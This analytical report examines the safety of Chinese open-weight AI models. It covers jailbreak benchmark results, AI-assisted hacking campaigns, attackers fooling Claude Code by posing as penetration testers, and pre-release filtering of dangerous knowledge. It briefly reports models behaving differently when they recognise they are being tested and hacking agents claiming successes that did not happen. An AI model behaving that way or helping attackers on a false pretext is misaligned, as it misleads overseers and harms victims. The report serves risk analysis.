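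A model may also recognise that it's in one of these tests and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites studies that found this in open-weight and closed models. One outside evaluator declined to say whether a leading model was well behaved, because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. If the model treated the situation as a game, bad behaviour may also be less alarming than it looks.

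Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy that assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, has found honesty problems across the industry. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises its first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, which tracked models from 15 developers worldwide. On MASK, an honesty test, only four models scored above 80, and 30 percent of models scored below 50. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced newer results under the headline claim that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

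### Comparing a download with a hosted service

CAISI's safety tests compared Claude and GPT models running behind their usual public filters with GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models running without filters, as someone who downloads them might run them. CAISI states this, but headlines comparing the results usually omit it. TechRepublic says that CAISI's 2025 evaluation tested "the AI models" on locally run weights, which can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4 because their weights aren't public.

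A hosted service's filter can greatly change the results of a safety test. Suppose a model's trained-in refusals stop 80 percent of harmful requests and the filter catches 90 percent of the rest. A tester would find that the hosted service answers 2 percent of harmful requests, while a downloaded copy with the same weights but no filter answers 20 percent, ten times as many.

CAISI's comparison still answers a useful question. Someone who wants help with an attack can choose between an American service with filters and a Chinese model without them, so it matters which one is more likely to help. But the results don't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully than Anthropic did. Different questions need different comparisons:

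| Question | Fair comparison |
|---|---|
| What can the public get from each company's own app or API? | Hosted services, each with its usual filters |
| Which developer trained better refusals into its model? | Both models without filters |
| Which leading model is easiest to misuse? | American services with filters, Chinese downloads without |
| Are Chinese open-weight models less safe than Western ones? | Downloads from both, without filters |
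| Which model should a company build a product on? | Each model with the filters the company would use |

CAISI used unfiltered versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in its capability tests. It could have run the refusal and hijacking tests on them too, which would have shown how much of the American models' lead came from filters rather than training.

A tester can also measure how much a filter adds by running the same model with and without it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compares K3 on Moonshot's own service, which has a filter, with K3 on another company's servers, without one. But Agarwal left the model's reasoning on in the test on Moonshot's service and turned it off in the other, so either the filter or the reasoning could explain a difference in the results.

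A company that runs a Chinese model can add a safeguard such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. This helps a business that wants to keep its customers or agents out of trouble, but people who want harmful answers won't install it.

### Open models against open models

Open-weight models from other countries are the fairest baseline for Chinese ones, and the comparison doesn't show a simple divide between China and the West. *ForesightSafety Bench* (February 2026) measured how often models produced harmful answers with and without jailbreaks. The table shows the overall results for its basic safety questions, in percent.

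| Open-weight model | Developer | Without jailbreaks | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 1.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 11.7 | 45.3 |

One of Meta's two models did better than DeepSeek-V3.2 and the other did worse, while Z.ai's GLM-4.7 resisted jailbreaks best of all five. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave harmful answers more than 30 percent of the time under jailbreaks. One of the two DeepSeek models failed almost five times as often as the other, although they share a version number, so a result for one DeepSeek model can't be assumed to hold for the others. All these models are older than the ones CAISI tested in July, but GLM-4.7's result suggests that GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks is less likely to be a fluke.

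*aiXamine* (August 2026) is more favourable to the American models. Among open-weight models, it found the strongest refusals in Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, which matched or beat closed models. Open-weight models can therefore have strong refusals, at least until someone removes the safeguards. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored nearly perfectly on several tests but much worse on two others, which suggests that their training covered some kinds of harm better than others. Across all nine benchmark categories, gpt-oss-120b averaged 78.7 and the closed GPT-5 averaged 81.8.

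CAISI's 2025 results may support the same conclusion. The American models it compared with DeepSeek's included gpt-oss, which also has open weights. If the reported compliance range of 5 to 12 percent under jailbreaks includes gpt-oss, open weights alone can't explain DeepSeek's far higher rate. DeepSeek could have trained its models to refuse more reliably and still published them.

There is little comparable evidence on European models. Mistral received an F for current harms in the AI Safety Index, but the reviewers relied largely on policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the grade can't replace running Mistral's models through the same tests.

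Concordia AI's first monitoring report also found that safeguards varied among American companies. Only the Claude and GPT families scored above 80 out of 100 on every safeguard test. At least one Google model therefore scored 80 or lower on some test, as did models from every Chinese developer in the study. Overall, 40 percent of the models scored above 80 and 20 percent scored below 60.

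## Does releasing the weights increase misuse?

Publishing a model's weights gives up the controls a host could later use against attackers, so it probably makes some misuse easier. The known attacks from 2026 don't show how much easier. Hackers clearly like DeepSeek's models, but investigators rarely say whether the hackers ran downloaded copies or used a hosted service, as they would have to with a closed model.

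### Why nobody can take a release back

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, which UK AISI says is often easy. A private copy also runs without a host's filters, monitoring or account controls.

The developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model after release. Suppose a tester finds, six months after launch, that a model is unusually good at attacking hospital networks. If the model is closed, its host can add a filter or switch it off. If it is open-weight, the developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working and attackers have no reason to update. UK AISI therefore calls the misuse risk from releasing models with dangerous abilities "persistent and irreversible".

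ARTEX is a Chinese program that connects to a language model and uses it to run a team of hacking agents. Its developer published the code in July 2026 for authorised security testing and took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies and a commercial edition kept spreading, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. ARTEX has no model of its own, but a developer trying to recall a model's weights would face the same problem.

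If nobody can fix a model after its release, defenders have to prepare beforehand, and the capability lag is roughly the time they have. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026. If the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI reported for hacking had held, open models would have matched them between August and November. In July, Kimi K3 was still well short of both.

This preparation time only helps organisations that act on it. In one of the autumn's attacks, hackers entered a Greek government network with keys from a 2022 file. The organisation had probably never replaced those keys, so a few more months' warning would probably not have helped. Smaller organisations also may not get access to the newest closed models while those models are still ahead, as happened with Mythos Preview.

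### Compared with what?

People who defend open releases usually answer with an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If hackers can break into 30 of 100 companies with their existing tools, and 33 when they also have a new open-weight model, the model's marginal effect is three break-ins, even if they used it in all 33. Journalists would probably describe all 33 as AI attacks.

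Attackers have other options, including closed models. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) describes servers that pool accounts for leading American models and resell access to users in China. The internet security company Team Cymru found more than 80,000 of them. The American provider can't see who is using a relay, so it has trouble enforcing bans and spotting abuse. But it can still read and filter the requests, which no one can do with a private copy of an open model.

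Many attacks also don't need a strong model. Hackers using ARTEX often got in through weak or known passwords on accounts without two-factor authentication, according to UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. Criminals used these methods long before language models existed.

The marginal-risk argument has a weakness when developers release a new model every few weeks, because the effects add up even if each release looks harmless compared with the one before. If ten releases in a row each raise the number of successful attacks by 5 percent, the total rises by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The marginal-risk argument also implies that a developer achieves less by holding back a model when an equally capable one is already available for download.

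AI can also make familiar attacks much faster. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. An attacker who could break into one company at a time may now be able to attack dozens at once. AI therefore adds to what attackers could do without it, but a hosted model could have the same effect as an open-weight one.

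### The Vapor Panda attacks

In late October 2026, CrowdStrike reported the largest of the hacking campaigns described here. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* summarises the report. A Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX on 17 October. Over the next 11 days, the group used a single controller to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence companies. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

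A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. ARTEX's main agent divided the work among planning and working agents. These agents kept a shared record of what they learned, and when one way in failed, they tried another.

In the Greek case, the operator gave an agent the 2022 file from the organisation's mail server. The agent used the keys in it to forge an administrator's login and read people's email. In one user's sent mail, it found settings for the VPN, which lets staff reach the internal network from outside. It combined these with a key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak, and got into the network. CrowdStrike didn't name the organisation. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* links the case to an attack on the Greek foreign ministry, but this is the newspaper's own inference. The head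 of Greece's cybersecurity authority has blamed the ministry attack on a known Chinese group.

CrowdStrike has given two figures for how many attacks succeeded. In its report, it confirmed follow-on activity at nine organisations, where the group installed malware and began exploring the network. But according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets*, CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the hackers had compromised about 140 organisations. The larger figure includes cases where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded.

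The nine confirmed cases are best read as a minimum, because CrowdStrike can't inspect every victim's systems. The figure of 140 could be too high if it relies on the agents' own accounts of their work. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that researchers at Check Point, another security company, found that ARTEX agents still fail and sometimes claim successes that didn't happen. CrowdStrike also sells protection against these attacks. Its advice to potential victims, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, includes installing detection software such as its own Falcon sensor.

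Other companies' analysts have been more restrained about AI hacking. iTnews reports that Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the activity his team studied a "warning shot" from unskilled hackers and said there was no evidence yet of attacks without a human in control. Google's security subsidiary Mandiant said the underlying techniques hadn't changed. Kaspersky concluded something similar about a separate campaign, which left familiar signs of an attack on the victims' computers.

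### Whose copy of DeepSeek?

The accounts of CrowdStrike's findings don't establish whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used its hosted service. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may have saved money by running models on its own systems. If the group used the hosted service instead, DeepSeek failed to stop the attacks, and publishing the weights made no difference to the group's access.

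In an alert of 13 November, the FBI gave the clearest explanation of why hackers choose DeepSeek. It said that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX, and attributed this to their capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". A closed model could have all three features. Hackers don't need to remove a model's refusals if it already helps anyone who claims to be a security tester.

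The FBI and CrowdStrike may be able to tell whether the attacker used DeepSeek's hosted service or a private copy of the model. ARTEX can use any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so its settings should normally include the model's address. An address belonging to DeepSeek would indicate the hosted service, and one on the attacker's own network would indicate a private copy.

CrowdStrike had such settings in an earlier case. Between late September and early October, a hacker attacked South Korean financial institutions with ARTEX and left prompts, session histories and configuration files in public folders. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, the hacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which had come out weeks earlier, and also ran Claude Code and Grok. TechRadar doesn't say where the DeepSeek model was running.

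Another ARTEX campaign depended on hosted models. Between early October and early November, AI agents searched for API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid service. They stole keys from poorly protected AI applications, checked that they worked and used them to pay for more searching, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, which relays Amazon's findings. The hackers apparently found it worthwhile to steal access to hosted models even though they could have downloaded a model for free.

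Attackers can also look for copies that other people have installed. In IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), researchers describe someone scanning the internet for unprotected models by sending a simple question about the number of US states. They recorded the question about 27,000 times. A hacker who finds such a model can use it without an account and leave its owner to pay for the computing. Open weights make this easier because companies can install the models on their own servers and may forget to protect them. The researchers did not report seeing anyone plan attacks with the models found this way.

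### What TeamT5 found

In August 2026, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. Its researchers couldn't always tell which model the groups used, but found DeepSeek especially popular. NDTV, which carried the report, describes scripts and logs from several groups. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code that exploits security flaws, and Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

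The groups might also have hired more people or received new orders, so the doubling doesn't measure how much AI contributed. But scripts and logs are better evidence that hackers used AI than a guess based on an attack's speed.

TeamT5 says hackers choose DeepSeek because it performs well, costs little to run, has weak safeguards and can be customised. Of these advantages, only customisation depends much on access to the weights. A group could fine-tune a copy on its own hacking tools. But the examples in the report involve writing code and gathering information, which a hosted model can also do, and none involves this kind of fine-tuning.

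### Attacks with Claude and ChatGPT

Attackers have used American closed models in serious attacks too. In September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on its own, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, which summarises Anthropic's report. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences.

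The case supports both sides of the argument. A determined group was able to misuse a closed model despite its safeguards. But Anthropic noticed the activity and stopped it, which it could not have done if the group had been running a private copy of the model.

TeamT5 found that another group, Slime22, had also posed as security testers to get Claude Code's help inside a Taiwanese technology company. The security firm CyCraft found that a small company selling hacking tools had asked ChatGPT to help decrypt messages from a stolen Signal database during an attack on a Western think tank. Outside hacking, Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed AI to plan attacks, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

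Some hackers combine open and closed models. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign in which DeepSeek V4 Pro did the reasoning that Claude would have restricted, such as working out how to get past security measures, while Claude Code carried out commands after the hackers deceived it about their purpose. Claude's safeguards apparently made the attackers' work harder, and they used DeepSeek to get around them. This is some of the better evidence that adding a permissive model lets hackers do more than they could with a stricter one alone, but it doesn't separate the effect of weak safeguards from the effect of open weights.

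Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went much further in November, claiming that all AI attacks were coming from Chinese models, but attackers have also used Claude and ChatGPT. He also said Iran had used a Chinese model in attacks that disabled refrigeration in French supermarkets. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that he offered no evidence for this and that Chinese state media denied it.

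### The cases compared

Little is known about how the hackers in the table accessed Chinese models. In two cases, the attackers may have run models on their own machines. In the first, from Kaspersky, Chinese-speaking hackers attacked schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. Help Net Security says the model ran on the attackers' control server, though this could mean only that the software calling the model ran there. In the second, the South Korean security company Genians found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean group, had used or experimented with local language models.

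| Case | Models | Downloaded or hosted? |
|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | Mostly DeepSeek, plus an unidentified commercial model | Unknown |
| South Korean financial institutions | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Claude, Grok | Hosted for Claude, unknown for the others |
| Theft of AI keys | Not named | Hosted when using the stolen keys |
| Groups studied by TeamT5 | Mostly DeepSeek and other open models | Unknown |
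| Campaign described by Deepwatch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude | Hosted for Claude, unknown for DeepSeek |
| Schools and universities in Africa and Latin America | Not named | Possibly on the attackers' server |
| Kimsuky | Local models, not named | Probably downloaded |
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Claude | Hosted |
| Slime22 | Claude | Hosted |
| Hacking-tool company | ChatGPT | Hosted |

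The Kimsuky case is the only one with fairly direct signs of downloaded models, and a local model could be Chinese, American or European. But attacks with private copies may be much more common than the table suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI can find misuse in their own records. Investigators usually discover a private copy only if the attackers leave files exposed or someone seizes their computers, so a careful group running its own model would probably never appear in such a table.

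Some attacks would be impossible without downloadable weights. Researchers have built a self-replicating computer worm that runs entirely on local open-weight models, according to a headline listed by Mondaq. A company can cut off a worm that depends on its hosted model by closing the account, but not one that finds or brings its own model. The worm is a research demonstration, not a known criminal attack.

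### Cost and skill

The price difference between models is large enough to affect which ones hackers use. UK AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much.

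In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the limit for an attempt on UK AISI's simulated company network. At the same cost per token as those attempts, the intrusion would have cost about $1,200 with Opus and $17 with V4 Pro. The estimate is rough because the cost per token depends on how much text a model writes and rereads. A government-backed group could easily afford either amount for one target, but 200 intrusions of that size would cost about $240,000 with Opus or $3,300 with V4 Pro.

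Renting chips to run a private copy isn't necessarily cheaper than using a hosted model. V4.1-Flash takes up about 550 gigabytes, so it needs at least four chips with 180 gigabytes of memory each. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, they cost about $380 a day, enough to pay for more than 20 intrusions at V4 Pro's hosted price. Kimi K3, at eight bits per parameter, would need at least 16 chips and cost more than $1,500 a day. TeamT5 hadn't recorded any attack with K3 and thinks it is too expensive for hackers to run. A private copy of a smaller model may still be worth the cost to a group that wants to hide its targets from the host.

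DeepSeek's low prices don't depend on open weights, because a company could sell a closed model just as cheaply. But publishing the weights lets other companies host the model and compete on price, which may push prices down further. It also lets an attacker choose the host with the weakest controls.

A cheap model may still need a skilled operator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a hacker's agent, running on DeepSeek, that searched for recent security flaws and tried to exploit three of them on its own. The agent helped find promising targets, but all three attempts failed because of the targets' login settings. The hacker then exploited a different flaw manually and took data.

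The FBI, by contrast, warned that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. Both accounts could be right, because automation may be enough to break into a company with weak passwords but not a better-protected one.

### What defenders gain

Security teams can use the same models. A company investigating a break-in may not want to send stolen customer records or details of its network to an outside AI provider. With an open-weight model, it can analyse them on its own servers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 this way in July.

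UK AISI also counts permanence as a benefit. A hospital, for example, can build a security tool around a downloaded model without worrying that the model will disappear. Researchers also need the weights for some safety work, including some of UK AISI's own.

Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends partly on whether attackers or defenders act first. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw. A defender may use a cheap model to find that flaw, but then someone has to write a patch and every affected organisation has to install it. In principle, a software company can scan its code and fix flaws before release. For old systems that nobody maintains, attackers probably gain more than defenders.

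Dario Amodei, whose company sells closed models, wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk", as quoted by Semafor. He also suggested that all powerful models, open or closed, should undergo safety testing. His claim about risk follows from developers' loss of control over a model after releasing its weights, but it doesn't include an estimate of the added risk or a comparison with the benefits of release.

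### Biological weapons

It is easier to test whether a model will answer dangerous biology questions than whether its answers help someone make a weapon. CAISI measured willingness to answer, and found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Other tests measure knowledge, such as whether a model can explain how a virus spreads or spot a mistake in a laboratory procedure.

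Neither kind of test measures uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with other available help

Other sources of help include textbooks, search engines and any answers closed models provide. A model could score very well on a knowledge test but add little for a trained biologist who already knows the answers. It might add more for a beginner who doesn't know what to look up, but the beginner could still fail for lack of materials, equipment or practical skill.

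To measure uplift, researchers could randomly assign beginners to two groups and give both the same harmless laboratory tasks, chosen to require skills similar to those needed for misuse. One group would use an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and the other would use the internet and ordinary hosted AI services. Even if the open-weight model doubled the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, the researchers would need more than 400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

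Such a trial would also take months, and developers would release stronger models in that time. Results from an older model could still be a useful guide, but they wouldn't measure the uplift from the open-weight models of 2026. How readily GLM-5.2 answers doesn't measure that uplift either.

The defenders' preparation time is also less reassuring in biology. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days and send the fix to customers over the internet. Developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine usually takes much longer than the lag UK AISI estimated for hacking, an estimate that doesn't apply to biology. Even a small uplift in biology could therefore matter more than a large increase in ordinary hacking if it raised the chance of an attack that killed many people.

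## Can dangerous abilities be removed before release?

Developers can remove some dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it, but so far this has only slightly reduced hacking ability. When Moonshot filtered security material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on an internal hacking test fell by 9.5 percentage points but was still more than twice that of its predecessor, K3. Filtering has worked much better for biology, though only in experiments with small models.

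A developer can also train the finished model in ways that make its safeguards harder to undo, publish a weaker version, delay releasing the weights until others have had time to fix their software, or keep the weights private.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning. According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the mid-training data, the selected text a developer uses between the initial training and the final stages.

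For the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then compared this version with one trained on everything, using a test called xdev-bench-hard. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model gets the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts to run code of its choice on the target, with the software's protections switched on.

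The scores come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, which reproduces Moonshot's results table. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21 tasks.

| Model | Score (percent) | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without filtering (unreleased) | 90.5 | 19 |
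| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |

All five scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after filtering, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The released model solved ten more tasks than K3, which is much harder to explain by chance.

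Even if the results are taken at face value, the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement. The score rose by 47.7 points with filtering and would have risen by 57.2 without it. The filter looks somewhat better when measured by the share of unsolved tasks, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent, but that failure rate won't much hinder an attacker who needs only one working exploit.

Maier is right that comparisons with and without filtering are rare and useful. Most developers who say they reduced a dangerous ability don't publish how strong it was before.

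### Why so much hacking ability remained

Colville reports that Moonshot says better programming data made the model better at hacking in general. This is plausible because writing an exploit is mostly programming. According to *ExploitGym*, a benchmark in which agents try to turn a known flaw into a working attack, an agent has to work out how a program arranges its data in memory, adapt when an attempt fails and keep making progress over many steps. Programmers need the same skills to fix a crash.

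K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at ordinary programming. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 13 percent for K3, according to kv.by. Filtering out everything useful for exploits would also remove much of what teaches a model to debug, which would defeat the purpose of a programming model.

But Moonshot's comparison can't show that general programming skill explains all the hacking ability that remained. K3.1 Pro began as K3, and the filtering that Maier describes covers only the later stages of training, so the model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training text. The filter may also have missed some material, which outsiders can't check without the data. Training a model from scratch without security text would show how much hacking ability comes from programming alone, but this would be very expensive at K3's size.

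Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is another sign that hacking ability can grow quickly late in training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai improved the model's programming and agentic work solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint British and American test in July, while GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 in Moonshot's table. The scores come from different testers, but test settings alone probably don't explain a 30-point gap.

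This is also a problem with publishing a weaker version. GLM-5.2 and K3 were already public, so someone else could in principle have trained them further as Z.ai and Moonshot did. Few criminals have the computing power for reinforcement learning on that scale, but a government might.

### How close is it to Mythos 5?

Colville reports that by the time Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November 2026, Artificial Analysis had independently tested the model and given it the highest score of any open-weight model on its cybersecurity benchmarks. K3.1 Pro also refused no questions on safety grounds, unlike Alibaba's Qwen. Users therefore don't seem to need a jailbreak to use the hacking ability that remained after filtering.

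Colville also writes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 beats K3.1 Pro by only 3 percentage points on "a key cybersecurity benchmark". He doesn't name it, but it may be ExploitBench, on which Moonshot reports a score of 74.7 for K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI notes that ExploitBench tests attacks on known Chrome flaws, all of which have patches. It doesn't measure whether a model can find new flaws, which Mythos became known for doing.

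ExploitBench gives partial credit, as K3's July result showed, so two models scoring 3 points apart could differ considerably in how many attacks they complete. If the benchmark is ExploitBench, the result would still show a remarkable change since July, with K3.1 Pro close to Mythos 5 at one difficult part of hacking.

Moonshot's table shows larger gaps with other American models.

| Benchmark | K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
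|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | 83.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 34.5 | 42.4 |

These aren't like-for-like comparisons. Maier notes that Moonshot took some competitors' scores from public rankings and other companies' documents and produced others itself.

The gaps matter because Moonshot justifies the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot adds that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The American models in the table can't support that claim, because all three came out in September. The best evidence for it is the July tests, in which the leading American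 models averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench, only 1.5 points above Moonshot's own figure for K3.1 Pro. The test settings may also have differed.

Moonshot's principle also allows open models to become much more dangerous, as long as closed ones stay ahead. K3.1 Pro scored 20 points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.3, the other open-weight model with a score in the table. An attacker who can't get past the safeguards on Opus 5.5 gains a lot from such a release, even if Opus 5.5 is better.

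Moonshot argues that defenders also benefit, especially teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. It wants these abilities to spread gradually instead of remaining "in a few proprietary systems" (quoted by Colville). But the filter will probably make the model less useful to defenders too.

As with K3, the cost of running such a large model may limit misuse more than the filter does, at least for now. IT之家 reports that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter.

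### Why filtering works better in biology

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers, from EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without dual-use biology.

The researchers began with a list of technical terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers and similar documents. A program searched the training text for these terms, kept the 91.6 percent of documents that contained fewer than two, and sent the rest to a classifier, a small model trained to tell worrying biology from harmless text. This two-stage filter used less than 1 percent as much computing as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms,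 about one in twelve.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on biology text, the models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. By comparison, people can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps.

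A model trained to refuse still contains the dangerous knowledge, so a little fine-tuning is enough to bring it out. If the knowledge was filtered out of the training data instead, the model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

The researchers also tested a method called circuit breaking, which is meant to keep a finished model from using its dangerous knowledge. It trains the model to scramble its internal signals when it processes harmful text, but to process harmless text as before. Filtering resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as well as the best methods of this kind.

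The attack was still cheap, though. By the rule of thumb for training compute, fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At the speed per chip that DeepSeek reached with V3, the attack would take one chip about ten hours and cost $20 at $2 an hour. The attacker would also need about 3,000 books' worth of text. The experiment shows that filtering makes tampering much harder, but a well-funded group could spend thousands of times more on the attack.

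The models were also weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered model scored 50 percent on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would score 25 percent. They tested the models on harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, not on the ability to make one. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the training data that remains.

Filtered models could also still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. This weakness matters more for AI agents, because a search tool might put such information there. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods work better together. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

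Dangerous biology is easier to filter out of training data than hacking. Knowledge of how a particular virus mutates appears mostly in specialist papers full of distinctive terms, and a model can't easily deduce it from chemistry textbooks. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming because they share the same vocabulary and often the same examples. Filtering also affects different users. A bank can still use a model that knows little virology, but removing knowledge of memory errors makes a model less useful to almost every programmer.

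In September 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI suggested filtering as a possible safeguard for open models, according to Colville. Moonshot has since tested it on K3.1 Pro, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. But Moonshot compared the two versions as trained, so its results don't show whether the reduction survives fine-tuning. It probably wouldn't survive for long, because the released model already solves most of the tasks that the other version solves.

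### Releasing less, later or not at all

Tencent also reduced Hy4's hacking ability before releasing it in November, according to Ding and Anderson. They write that such changes are "stifling" Chinese models' ability to aid attacks. That is clearly too strong for K3.1 Pro and could be true of Hy4, but their article gives no scores from before and after the change. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk. Li has a stake in the matter because his company evaluated Hy4 for Tencent's system card, though his caution fits Moonshot's results.

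With GLM-5.3, Z.ai relied more on its two-week delay and its warnings to organisations with vulnerable systems. A warning helps if the organisation can fix the flaw in time. Two weeks may be enough for a cloud company that controls its own servers, but not for a hospital that has to wait for a supplier's update. The delay also doesn't protect against flaws that Z.ai missed and an attacker later finds.

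Waiting also lets the developer watch how people use the hosted model and see which attacks they attempt while the developer can still block them. Moonshot left itself little room for this by fixing K3.1 Pro's publication date in advance, as Z.ai had with GLM-5.3.

Alibaba went furthest by withholding the weights of Qwen4-Max, its flagship model. Of these measures, only this one keeps the model under the developer's control. Alibaba may have had other reasons, since closed models are easier to charge for and China had just proposed export limits on AI hacking tools. If K3.1 Pro or V4.1-Flash is as good at hacking, withholding Qwen4-Max does little to reduce misuse.

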